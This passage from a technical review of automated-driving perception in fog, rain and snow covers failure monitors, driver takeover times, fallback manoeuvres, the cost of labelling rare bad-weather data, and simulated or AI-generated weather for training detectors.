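| Yatbaz and colleagues, missed objects | All nuScenes test scenes | 50% | 24% |
| | All nuScenes test scenes | 95% | 76% |
| *Lost in Fog*, changed explanations | Light added fog | 77% | 4% |
| | Heavy added fog | 60% | 10% |

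The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked, but they suggest that heavy fog is much easier to recognise than an individual miss. Of the 6,019 test frames that Yatbaz and colleagues used, 918 contained a miss. If their monitor catches half of these, it raises about 460 correct alarms and 1,220 false ones. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so that is a false alarm about every two seconds of driving without a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues fairly describe their monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, rather than a safety mechanism in its own right.

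### Comparing the sensors with one another

A vehicle can check its camera against its radar without labels or any knowledge of what fog looks like, but a disagreement does not show which sensor is right. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote does not always solve this. In fog, the camera and the lidar can both miss a car that the radar detects, and the vote would then discard the only correct reading.

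*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector combining several sensors may keep working when one degrades, but that this can hide the fault. The car then keeps driving with less redundancy, and another fault may leave it unable to detect its surroundings.

Possenti and colleagues review a method by Jin and colleagues that assumes the radar is working and uses it to find faults in the camera and lidar. That assumption is reasonable in fog but not in a cloudburst like the one at the British test site, where the radar echo almost vanished. Possenti and colleagues also note that most diagnostic models learn from data dominated by weather, with few hardware or software faults. They therefore released 94 routines that add artificial faults to recordings and label each frame with the fault's type and severity. Engineers can use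 these routines to measure how many faults a monitor catches, but only for the kinds of fault that the routines include.

### Can general AI models judge what a sensor can see?

A model that interprets images and text could in principle reason about visibility as a person does. *ObsDriveBench* tests this with multiple-choice questions about real drives in K-Radar. Yan and colleagues labelled objects as fully, partly or not at all observable by each sensor, then asked models about these labels, which sensor gave the best view and whether the sensors agreed. Averaged over these questions, GPT-5 scored 41.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.7 percent. They scored only 19.4 and 27.7 percent, respectively, when choosing the best sensor.

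Most models reliably chose the cautious action but did much worse at identifying what was dangerous. GPT-5 identified the risk in 53 percent of cases and correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe in 54 percent. A car with such a model might slow down whenever there is fog but be unable to judge how much it needs to slow.

Weather may not be the main cause of the low scores. When asked how well a sensor could pick up an object, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 56 percent of the time in normal weather and 57 percent in fog. GPT-5 did better in sleet than in normal weather. The models received lidar and radar data as overhead pictures. They had probably rarely seen such pictures before, so some of their errors may come from misreading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped to refine the labels before people checked them, which could favour it.

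Yan and colleagues raised a small open model's average score on the observability questions from 43.7 to 65.3 percent by training it first on normal weather and then on bad weather. The training and test questions came from the same data set and labelling process, so some of the gain may not carry over to other cars.

### From the first fog to the brakes

Suppose a car enters a fog bank on a motorway at 110 km/h, and visibility drops to 60 metres. The software takes 1 second to recognise the fog because it needs consistent results from several frames. It then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, down to the 73 km/h limit calculated above. The car covers 31 metres before it recognises the fog and another 87 while it slows. For nearly 120 metres, it is going too fast to stop for an obstacle that appears at the limit of visibility, assuming the same 1.5-second reaction time to obstacles.

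If the software alerts the driver instead of braking, the car travels further while the driver responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines *takeover time* as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one earlier analysis of 520 cases, the study means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. In the motorway example, an average takeover adds 83 metres, for a total of about 200.

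Some drivers need much more time than average, so an allowance based on the mean is too short for many people. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation.

Measurements in fog are rarer. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, put 30 people in a driving simulator, where they watched videos while the car drove at 80 km/h. After the takeover request, they took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to steer, brake or accelerate. Light fog, with visibility of 140 metres, made no significant difference to either time. In those 7 seconds the car travelled 156 metres, farther than the driver could see in the fog.

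The second delay shrank to 2.73 seconds when the car in front braked hard. People respond faster when the danger is obvious, but in fog it may not become obvious until it is too late.

In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two driver-assistance cars on a closed track with sharp curves and stationary obstacles. Neither car asked the driver to take over, though both gave warnings in some tests. The researchers concluded that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds for a takeover that requires braking. The only participants were two experienced drivers who knew the procedure, so an ordinary driver might need longer.

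Putting these times into the stopping formula, with 60 metres of visibility and braking at 7 metres per second squared, gives the following limits:

| Who brakes | Time before braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself (assumed time) | 0.5 s | 92 km/h |
| An attentive driver | 1.5 s | 73 km/h |
| Average takeover, Liang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 56 km/h |
| Takeover with braking, Li and colleagues | 4.1 s | 43 km/h |
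| Average takeover, Peng and colleagues | 7.0 s | 29 km/h |

A handover is therefore far too slow a response to an obstacle that emerges from fog. The vehicle has to request it when visibility starts to fall, before there is anything to avoid. In the Tesla crashes, warnings that came just before impact were of little use to the drivers for the same reason, and sometimes no warning came at all.

### Slowing, handing over, pulling over or not starting

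Slowing down is usually the best first response. It takes effect at once, shortens the stopping distance and does little harm if the alarm was false. The car can also speed up again when the air clears. Slowing still carries some risk, because other drivers may be going too fast for the fog.

A car that stops in traffic because of a false alarm can create a danger where there was none. Suppose a driver comes up behind it at 90 km/h with 60 metres of visibility and the same reaction time and braking as before. If the car is still moving at 36 km/h, the driver can match its speed after closing about 39 metres of the gap. If it has stopped in the lane, the driver needs 82 metres to stop and hits it.

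Whether a handover helps depends on what has gone wrong. If mud covers a camera, the driver can still see through the windscreen and can take over well, given enough time. In fog, the driver sees little better than the camera does, so the car should slow down before or during the handover. Under the UN rules, a driver using a driver-assistance system remains responsible throughout, so the question of a handover hardly arises in law. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

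A draft Indian standard for automated lane keeping, published by ARAI, lists bad weather among the unplanned events in which the car must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure that reduces the danger to traffic. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find the shoulder, and check that nobody is standing on it, with the same sensors that have just degraded. It is therefore better to start the manoeuvre while the sensors still have some range.

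False alarms that seem rare for one car add up across a fleet. If each of 1,000 driverless taxis drives for 10 hours a day and stops needlessly once every 100 hours, the fleet makes 100 needless stops a day. Engineers can reduce needless stops by requiring stronger evidence for stopping than for slowing down. A car might slow by 20 km/h after a brief loss of contrast, but stop only if the lidar's range stays short for several seconds and the radar data support the same conclusion.

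Not starting the trip avoids both the handover and the stop. The European Commission's (2021) draft EU rules for automated vehicles listed a minimum range of vision in fog and maximum rainfall and snowfall among the limits on operation. An operator can compare such limits with a forecast before sending out a car. But forecasts do not show every patch of valley fog, so a car that sets off in clear air still needs to detect fog on the way.

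## Why is labelled data on rare and bad-weather scenes so scarce and costly?

Detectors, and many of the monitors that check them, need labelled recordings of bad weather. Each recording costs money because a car has to encounter the scene, someone has to find it among millions of ordinary frames, an annotator has to label it, and a reviewer has to check the label.

### Meeting the scene

Some of the best-known datasets deliberately exclude bad weather. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues filmed 50 cities, mostly in Germany, but did not record in heavy rain or snow, which they thought needed separate datasets. Datasets recorded in whatever weather occurred contain little fog. BDD100K, a large American dataset, has 10,000 images with a label for every pixel. For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool went through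 these images by hand and found 765 with snow, 345 taken at night, 213 with rain and 23 with fog. Pooling datasets helps only a little. According to *BTSeg* (2023), a benchmark that other researchers selected from four datasets contains 121 images of fog.

To get more bad-weather and night scenes, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video on Swiss roads and kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. They also had to drive every route again in clear weather, because the annotators needed those images for comparison.

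Accidents can't be predicted, so a recording drive can't be planned to capture one. Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, recorded a motorway in Munich from the roadside for 128 days. Their software counted 831,969 vehicles and 120 breakdowns, or one breakdown for about every 6,900 vehicles. The crash dataset they published has 48,144 labelled frames from only ten crashes. A network trained on it gets thousands of views of the same few scenes, so the number of frames is a poor measure of the dataset's variety.

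Researchers can make fog or rain themselves, but the sprinkler tests showed the drawbacks of doing so. The real recordings in *Fog-FWL* so far cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles. Even in natural weather, the recording car's sensors may be kept unusually clean. In *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) put their cameras in a waterproof box, coated its window and the lidar's cover with a water repellent, and wiped both regularly. This gave them usable recordings, but a taxi halfway through a shift in sleet will have dirtier sensors.

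### Finding one frame in 100,000

Suppose an object appears in 1 frame in 100,000 and a developer wants 1,000 examples of it. The recordings then have to contain about

1,000 × 100,000 = 100,000,000 frames.

Looking at 100 million frames for a minute each would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,000 people. Recording them is much faster. At two frames a second, they amount to about 14,000 hours of driving, which a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each on the road for 10 hours a day, would cover in about a day and a half.

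With a search tool, people have to check far fewer frames. If one in ten of its suggestions is right, they can get 1,000 examples by checking 10,000 frames, which takes about 170 hours. But if the tool finds only half of the examples, the developer needs 200 million frames instead of 100 million. The tool is also more likely to miss some kinds of example than others. It may find most wheelchairs but miss the ones that are far away or half hidden behind a parked car, which are the most useful for training a detector.

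It is also hard to find out how much the tool has missed. If 1 in 200,000 rejected frames contains the object, someone who checks 10,000 of them will probably not find the object.

Now suppose the developer needs the object in fog. If 1 frame in 200 is foggy, and the object is as common in fog as in clear air, it appears in fog in

1/100,000 × 1/200 = 1/20,000,000

of all frames. A thousand examples now take 20 billion frames, or 2.8 million hours of driving, which would keep the 1,000 taxis busy for about nine months. If the scene also has to be at night, and a quarter of the driving is, it takes three years. The two conditions are rarely independent in practice. Snowploughs are more common in snow, while wheelchair users may stay at home in it. Even so, the numbers explain why many developers generate such scenes instead of waiting for them.

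### A search by hand through 423,798 images

For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences took 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets and had every one checked. They hired a specialist company to mark 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including wheelchairs, firefighters, animals and fog.

The work took eight months and produced more than 513,000 boxes. Annotators spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total, and each image went through at least two reviews. The company had to label more than 98 percent of every batch correctly, which the researchers checked on a random tenth of the data. Even so, 30 of the 90 classes appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. An object as rare as the one in the example would appear about four times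 in the whole collection.

Because people had gone through every image, Embacher and colleagues could measure what search tools miss. They tested AI models that turn both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a tractor and the word "tractor" get similar lists. The software ranks all the images by how similar their lists are to the query's. The score is again mean average precision, which here reaches 100 percent if every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one.

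The best model, NARADIO, scored 14.3 percent with text queries and 8.3 percent with example images. On another measure it scored 17.9 percent, which means that for a class with 100 relevant images, about 18 of the first 100 results would be right. The average hides large differences between queries, as the scores of NARADIO and another model, BLIP2, show:

| Text query | BLIP2 | NARADIO |
|---|---|---|
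| Fog | 87% | 2% |
| Snow | 66% | 61% |
| Traffic cone | 29% | 59% |
| Construction worker | 16% | 18% |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 2% | 17% |
| Wheelchair | 1% | 6% |

NARADIO describes an image with 4,096 lists of numbers, each for one small patch, while BLIP2 uses 32. Small patches help with small objects but not with fog, which is a property of the whole scene. Embacher and colleagues found that the model could mistake a dirty windscreen for fog when it relied on local details.

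Finding foggy images is therefore fairly easy with the right model. In the example, a good fog search would cut the 20 billion frames to about 100 million foggy ones, but the developer would then have to find the wheelchair in them. The tools are weak at this, especially if the object is small. BLIP2 scored 13.5 percent on the largest third of objects and 1.5 percent on the smallest third. Fog makes the search harder because it hides small, distant objects first. Training BLIP2 on the SearchAD labels raised its overall score from 9.1 to 12.1 percent.

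### How Waymo mines its recordings

*Data mining* here means searching a large collection of recordings for scenes worth labelling. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo chose 4,021 clips of rare driving situations for a public dataset. Waymo's software had already labelled the recordings with objects, their movements and a map. Waymo used rules to search these labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control or a car cutting across the lane, and used Google's Gemini model to search the collection for certain rare objects.

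In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30 percent of it, roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

Three in ten suggestions were right, which is better than the one in ten assumed above. Xu and colleagues call the strategy highly effective, but they do not report checking the other 99.9 percent, so the trial does not show how many rare situations were missed. The rules can use only what the automatic labels contain. If Waymo's software failed to detect a pedestrian in fog, the rules could not select the scene on the basis of that pedestrian. Weather is not one of the 11 categories, although the criteria mention flooded roads and pedestrians crossing in low visibility.

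### What mining gains

nuScenes contains 493,322 labelled cars but only 11,859 bicycles. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, tested whether choosing the right scenes to label could make up for this. A detector first cut objects out of more than 40,000 images, and software picked out the unusual ones. A model that interprets images and text then described them, and Tsujimoto used the descriptions to select scenes with bicycles and motorcycles. The table shows how well a lidar detector did after training on different parts of the data:

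| Training data | mAP | Bicycles | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 43.3 | 7.5 | 31.1 |
| 10% at random, 10% mined | 44.7 | 11.2 | 34.6 |
| All of it | 56.3 | 37.4 | 55.3 |

For the same amount of labelling, mining raised the bicycle score by half but closed only about an eighth of the gap to the detector trained on everything. Tsujimoto compared the method only with random selection, so other ways of choosing scenes might do as well or better. Because the pipeline starts with a detector, it cannot select bicycles that the detector misses.

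The benefit is hard to measure because a test needs labels that identify rare objects. *VLMine* (2024), which also mines recordings with a model that interprets images and text, had to use size as a substitute on Waymo's data, counting unusually large vehicles and unusually short pedestrians as rare. The paper describes this as far from ideal.

Some researchers try to reduce the number of labelled examples a detector needs. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave a detector access to two general image models that had learned about objects and distances from large collections of other images. They report large gains on rare classes. This method should help most with objects that are rare but clearly visible, such as a construction worker on a sunny day, but it cannot restore the lidar points that fog has removed.

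### Labelling what annotators cannot see

An annotator marking objects in a foggy image sees the same faint shapes that the network receives. If she misses a pedestrian in a training image, the network learns to treat such shapes as background. If she misses one in a test image, the evaluation counts a correct detection of that pedestrian as a false alarm.

Sakaridis and colleagues dealt with this by having annotators label each image in two passes. In the first pass, the annotators saw only the bad-weather image and left out anything they could not identify for certain. In the second, they also had the video around that moment and a photograph of the same place in clear weather, matched by GPS. They could then correctly label a strip of snow that might have been road or pavement. The researchers marked every pixel whose label changed between the passes as uncertain, so others can test whether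 a network is also less confident there.

The clear-weather photograph helps annotators label roads, kerbs and buildings, but a pedestrian in the foggy image won't be in the same place in the clear one. For moving objects, annotators need other evidence from the same moment as the foggy image. Brödermann and colleagues gave them lidar data, neighbouring video frames and the output of an *event camera*, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. After the second pass, the labels contained about one and a half times as many separate objects as before.

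Those extra objects change the test results. Brödermann and colleagues trained a network on the final labels and tested how well it found and outlined everything in the scene. It scored 58.0 out of 100 against the first-pass labels and 46.9 against the final ones. Labels made from the image alone leave out much of what people cannot see in it, so a test that uses them overstates how well a network performs.

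Labelling the lidar data instead of the images would not have solved the problem, because in fog 43 percent of the labelled objects had fewer than ten lidar points and 22 percent had none. Such sparse data also rules out the cheapest labelling method, which *KITTI-360* (2021) used for ordinary street scenes. Its annotators marked objects once in a 3D model of the street, and software transferred the labels to all the images of that stretch.

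The reported times differ enormously:

| Dataset | Method | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360 | Labels in 3D, transferred to images | 45 seconds |
| Cityscapes, coarse | Rough outlines | Under 7 minutes |
| Cityscapes, fine | Every pixel | More than 1.5 hours |
| ACDC | Every pixel, two passes | 3.3 hours |
| MUSES | Every pixel, two passes, several sensors | More than 4.5 hours |

The last two took longer partly because annotators went over each image twice, not only because of the bad weather. In MUSES, each pass took half the annotation time, so the first pass took somewhat over two hours, compared with an hour and a half for a finely annotated Cityscapes image. Annotating all 2,500 MUSES images took 11,827 hours.

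At that rate, labelling 1,000 rare scenes takes more than 4,500 hours, compared with the 170 hours it took to check the search tool's suggestions. Annotators can draw boxes much faster than pixel-accurate outlines, but they need the same extra evidence for both when they cannot see the object.

### How far a few labels go

The first few bad-weather labels improve a network much more per image than later ones. Sakaridis and colleagues scored networks by how well their labelled areas overlapped with the correct ones, averaged over 19 classes. A network trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images scored 38.0 on ACDC. The same kind of network scored 47.1 when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. At 3.3 hours per image, labelling the first 100 took 330 hours and raised the score by 9 points, while labelling the other 1,500 took nearly 5,000 hours and raised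 it by another 8.

Labels from one condition also help in others, as these scores for a newer network show:

| Tested in | Trained on clear days (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on rain | Trained on snow | Trained on night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 55.6 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 70.5 | 49.6 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 59.2 |

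A developer with many labelled images of rain but few of fog can therefore get most of the accuracy in fog that training on fog images would give. Labels from other conditions help much less at night. Part of the gain over Cityscapes probably comes from differences in roads and camera, since all the ACDC images were taken in Switzerland and most of the Cityscapes images in Germany.

### Checking the labels

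Even in good weather, careful annotators do not fully agree. Cordts and colleagues had 30 Cityscapes images labelled twice by different people, and the labels matched for 96 percent of the pixels. Agreement rose to 98 percent when they left out pixels that either annotator marked as unclear. In bad weather, far more of the image is unclear. Brödermann and colleagues marked 24.5 percent of all pixels in MUSES as difficult to classify.

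Without a special procedure, annotators end up guessing how to label such pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues consider the bad-weather labels in BDD100K unreliable because its annotators treated those images like any others. The Woodscape labels for dirt on lenses had a similar weakness.

Missing labels are also a problem in K-Radar, the dataset behind many of the radar results above. *DinoRADE* found that some of its false alarms were real objects that nobody had labelled. If a detector reports 100 real cars and 20 of them have no label, its measured precision is 80 percent, even though every detection was correct.

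### Automatic labelling and its blind spots

A large network can label recordings much faster than people can, and a smaller network that runs in the car can then learn from those labels. But the smaller network may also learn the larger one's mistakes.

Suppose the labelling network finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in clear air but only 70 of 100 in fog. A small network that copies it perfectly will miss 30 pedestrians in fog, but its measured recall will be 100 percent if the labelling network also produced the test labels. If a better network finds the same 70 pedestrians and 20 of the missing 30, the test will count those 20 as false alarms. Its measured precision will drop to 78 percent, so the test will favour the worse network.

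Human reviewers catch only some of the errors in automatic labels. They can quickly delete a wrong box, but to find a missing one they have to search the whole image, which automatic labelling was supposed to make unnecessary.

A better safeguard is to give the labelling network more information than the car had at the time, such as later frames. A parked car that fog hides at 80 metres may be obvious at 20, and software can then add the label to the earlier frames. This does not help with objects the car never came close to. Extra sensors help only if they can detect what the others miss. K-Radar's second version filled in missing labels with software that used lidar and camera data, so a car that showed up only on radar could easily have stayed unlabelled.

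Automatic labels can also be inconsistent. Embacher and colleagues found that OpenAD, a dataset of unusual objects with 206 automatically generated classes, has separate classes called "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone".

Developers can measure these weaknesses if they keep some hand-labelled data for every condition. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a dataset from a car with five cameras, which drove four kinds of route in fog, rain, snow and several kinds of light, giving 25 combinations. Hand labels cover a sample spread across these combinations, and general AI models supply further labels for training standard detectors. Developers can use such a sample to check whether automatic labels that are good on a sunny campus are also good on a foggy motorway.

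### What the public datasets contain

| Dataset | Sensors | Conditions | Labelled images or frames | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Stereo camera | Daytime, no heavy rain or snow | 5,000 fine, 20,000 coarse | 50 cities, mostly German |
| nuScenes | Cameras, lidar, radar | Mostly clear, some rain and night | About 40,000, boxes | Boston, Singapore |
| BDD100K, pixel labels | Camera | 1,346 in fog, rain, snow or at night | 10,000 | United States |
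| Dark Zurich | Camera | Night | 201, every pixel | Zurich |
| ACDC | Camera | Fog, rain, snow, night | 4,006, every pixel | Switzerland |
| MUSES | Camera, event camera, lidar, radar | Fog, rain, snow, night; 500 clear | 2,500, every pixel | Switzerland |
| K-Radar | Cameras, lidar, 4D radar | Normal, fog, rain, sleet, snow | About 35,000, boxes | South Korea |

ACDC and MUSES together have nearly 1,600 foggy images with a label for every pixel, all from Switzerland. A network that does well on these images may do worse in foggy California, where the roads and signs are different.

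A dataset's frame count can also overstate how much usable camera data it contains. *DinoRADE* estimates that weather partly covers the camera image in 7,500 of K-Radar's frames, heavily covers it in 4,800 and completely covers it in 4,900. The completely covered frames are useful for testing what a car does without its camera, but a camera network cannot learn what other cars look like in snow from them.

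Datasets often lack labels for the weather itself. *LIORNet* (2026), a method for removing snow from lidar data, could not train directly on the Canadian winter dataset CADC because it has no labels for snow points. It trained instead on WADS, a dataset that labels each point of falling and settled snow.

### What company fleets hold

Waymo's mining trial covered more driving than any of these datasets. Its 6.4 million miles would take about 256,000 hours at an average of 25 mph. Waymo published 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, which come to about 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12. The clips contain camera video but no lidar or radar data. Waymo also replaced the city names with letters, so nobody outside the company can compare the clips with local weather records.

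Outside researchers therefore cannot check how many hours of dense fog the full collection contains, or how many people the automatic labels missed in those hours. Total mileage is a poor guide to how much bad weather the collection includes, because a fleet that stays off the road in heavy snow records no data in those conditions.

Customers' cars drive in more kinds of weather, but they cannot send everything they record to the manufacturer. Embacher and colleagues point out that collecting data this way is feasible only if software selects the scenes worth keeping. If that software runs in the car and fails to recognise a rare object in fog, the car discards the recording, and the manufacturer cannot search it later for what the software missed.

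## Can simulated weather or unlabelled recordings replace labelled data?

Developers can avoid some of this slow and costly labelling in several ways. They can use a program to add fog to a labelled clear-weather recording, and the original labels still fit. Simulators and video generators can produce scenes that no car has recorded, and a network can learn something from unlabelled recordings of real bad weather. These methods are useful only if the detector then performs better in real fog, rain or snow.

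### Adding fog to a lidar scan

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, turned clear lidar scans into foggy ones point by point. Each point has a distance R and a strength i, which measures how much light came back. The user chooses an extinction coefficient β, such as 0.06 per metre for a visibility of 50 metres. For every point, the program then takes these steps:

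1. It weakens the object's echo to i · exp(−2βR).
2. It calculates the echo from the fog itself. Droplets all along the beam return some light, so the program adds up their echoes in steps of 10 centimetres and finds the strongest value, which lies close to the sensor.
3. If the object's echo is stronger than the fog's, the point stays where it is and only becomes weaker.
4. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point along the beam to where that echo peaks. It also multiplies the new distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a neat circle around the car.

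At a visibility of 50 metres, fog reduces the echo from an object 30 metres away to 2.7 percent of its strength in clear air, so the fog's own echo can easily be stronger. The false points therefore appear mainly where the beam meets nothing nearby. Real scans show the same pattern. In one, false points filled the open side of a road but not the side with a hill.

The method makes several simplifications. It estimates the laser's power from each point's strength, i, as if all surfaces reflected equally well. The fog's echo is then i · K · R², where R is the point's distance and K depends only on the fog and the sensor. The object's echo is also proportional to i, so i cancels out when the program compares the two. As a result, a dark coat and a white van at the same distance disappear together, whereas in real fog the coat disappears first. The program also assumes that the fog is equally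 dense everywhere, and it never deletes a point, although a real lidar gets no echo from some pulses.

The assumed droplet size also matters. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared fog calculated from visibility alone with fog calculated from droplet sizes. The two methods gave similar detection results in moderate fog, but the visibility-only method was less reliable in dense fog. The comparison used only simulated fog.

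### What simulated fog and snow gained on real roads

Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on 786 real scenes in dense fog. The table gives the average precision for objects of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Cars, clear data only | Cars, simulated fog added | Pedestrians, clear data only | Pedestrians, simulated fog added |
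|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 48.0 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 42.8 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 39.1 | 25.4 | 29.5 |

Car detection scores rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points. On clear test scenes, the detectors trained only on clear data scored 74 to 77, so training with simulated fog closed 3 to 13 percent of the gap between clear and foggy scenes. Two of the five detectors became slightly worse at finding pedestrians.

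*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates snow by placing individual flakes at random around the sensor. For each laser beam, the program calculates how much of the beam each flake blocks and how strong an echo the flake returns, then keeps the strongest echo. A second program models wet roads, which reflect much of the light away from the car. It removes any point whose echo from the road is too weak to stand out from the sensor's noise.

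In tests of seven detectors on 1,404 real scans from heavy snowfall, training with both simulated snow and simulated wet roads raised average precision for cars by 0.5 to 2.1 points, averaged over three training runs per detector. The largest gain, from 39.7 to 41.8, was more than a third of the difference between that detector's scores in heavy snow and clear weather. Between 50 and 80 metres, though, its score rose only from 8.0 to 8.9.

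The simulated weather has to match the real weather. When Hahner and colleagues trained the same detectors on simulated fog and tested them in snow, most did slightly worse than when trained only on clear-weather data. More recent methods train a network on real scans to learn what the physical model leaves out. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for rain and snow and reports better detection. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) takes a similar approach and provides a collection of altered scans for other researchers to use.

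### From rendered streets to generated ones

A rendered simulator such as CARLA works like a video game. Engineers build the streets, choose the traffic and weather, and get exact labels because the program placed every object. But the images often look artificial, and rare scenes take a lot of work to build. Other simulators reconstruct a street in 3D from a recorded drive. Their images look much more realistic, but the quality drops when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, and the light and weather are hard to change.

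A *generative world model* is a network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. It produces new video from a road layout, a description or a driver's actions, and some models also produce matching lidar scans.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used such a model from NVIDIA to make training data. The software draws the lanes and object boxes from a labelled recording as a simple video. A language model rewrites the description of the scene for fog, rain, snow or night, and the NVIDIA model turns the simple video and new description into realistic video. Another model discards clips with obvious faults, such as vanishing objects. The original boxes then serve as labels for the remaining clips.

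These clips helped most when real data was scarce. A camera detector trained on 2,000 real clips had an average precision for vehicles of 26.5 in real fog. Adding an equal number of generated clips in each round of training raised this to 30.8. Training on 20,000 real clips gave 41.8, and adding generated clips to those gave 44.2. Generated clips therefore raised the smaller set's score by about 4 points, compared with about 15 from using ten times as much real data.

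The gain from generated video also shrank for finding lane markings in fog, from 9.4 percent with 2,000 real clips to 2.4 percent with 20,000. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect further gains from more varied clips. With 2,000 real clips, simple image effects that imitate bad weather gave more than half the gain that generated video did, so much of the benefit in fog may not need a world model.

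Adding too much generated data can lower a detector's score. Adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised a multi-camera detector's score in fog from 32.0 to 32.8, but adding equal numbers lowered it to 31.7. These differences are small, but they suggest that developers need to test the ratio of generated to real data as well as the generator.

### One truck full of trees

The most striking result concerns a rare object rather than bad weather. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector to recognise trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

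They first adapted their world model to the truck by training a small add-on with an equal mix of the rare clips and ordinary driving. The adapted model then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in various scenes. When they added these to 50,000 real clips, the detector's recall on 99 labelled boxes of such trucks rose from 1.0 to 69.7 percent (from 1 box to 69). Its overall mAP barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8.

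This is a large gain from very little real data, but the test is narrow. With so few recordings, the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of different trucks. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the test clips were separate from those used to adapt the generator. If the clips overlapped, the detector may partly have learned to recognise those particular trucks. They also give no count of false alarms, such as roadside trees reported as trucks.

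The case also depended on someone knowing what was missing, because a developer who has never thought of a tree-hauling truck will not use a generator to produce one.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA say about their world models

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. The system generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt. Examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and a flooded street. Waymo says simulating such events prepares its cars for them, but it gives no figures comparing the generated weather with real measurements.

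Two months later, a Waymo car detected floodwater but carried on, as described earlier. Waymo does not say whether it had tested the car's software on generated floods. Either way, a realistic picture of a flood is useful only if engineers have also decided correctly what the car should do there.

NVIDIA's newest simulator can generate up to 11 camera views and lidar, but the company writes in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) that showing it meets users' needs "still requires independent validation". *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a related system in which the driving software's actions determine the next generated frames. Engineers can use it to see what happens after the software makes a wrong decision, which a fixed recording cannot show.

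Generated weather can look realistic even if the fog has the wrong density or the lidar scan does not match the video. A prompt for "thick fog" does not set an extinction coefficient, so an engineer would have to measure how contrast falls with distance in the video to find out whether visibility is 50 or 150 metres, and then check that the lidar scan matches. In their own evaluation, Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether videos showed the requested weather. The model classified 76.6 percent of generated videos and 76.7 percent of real ones as showing it, but this yes-or-no test does not measure how dense the fog is.

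The other weakness is that generators also learn from recordings. Ren and colleagues point out that generators often struggle with extreme weather and accidents because real data contains few examples. Training on general video helps them reproduce how a snowstorm looks to a camera, but there is no comparable supply of lidar scans. For a tornado, there may be no real scan to compare with the generated one.

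### Letting a network label its own recordings

In *pseudo-labelling*, engineers use a detector trained on clear weather to label bad-weather recordings, then retrain it on those labels. As with other automatic labels, mistakes carry over, because retraining treats missed pedestrians as background and false detections as real objects.

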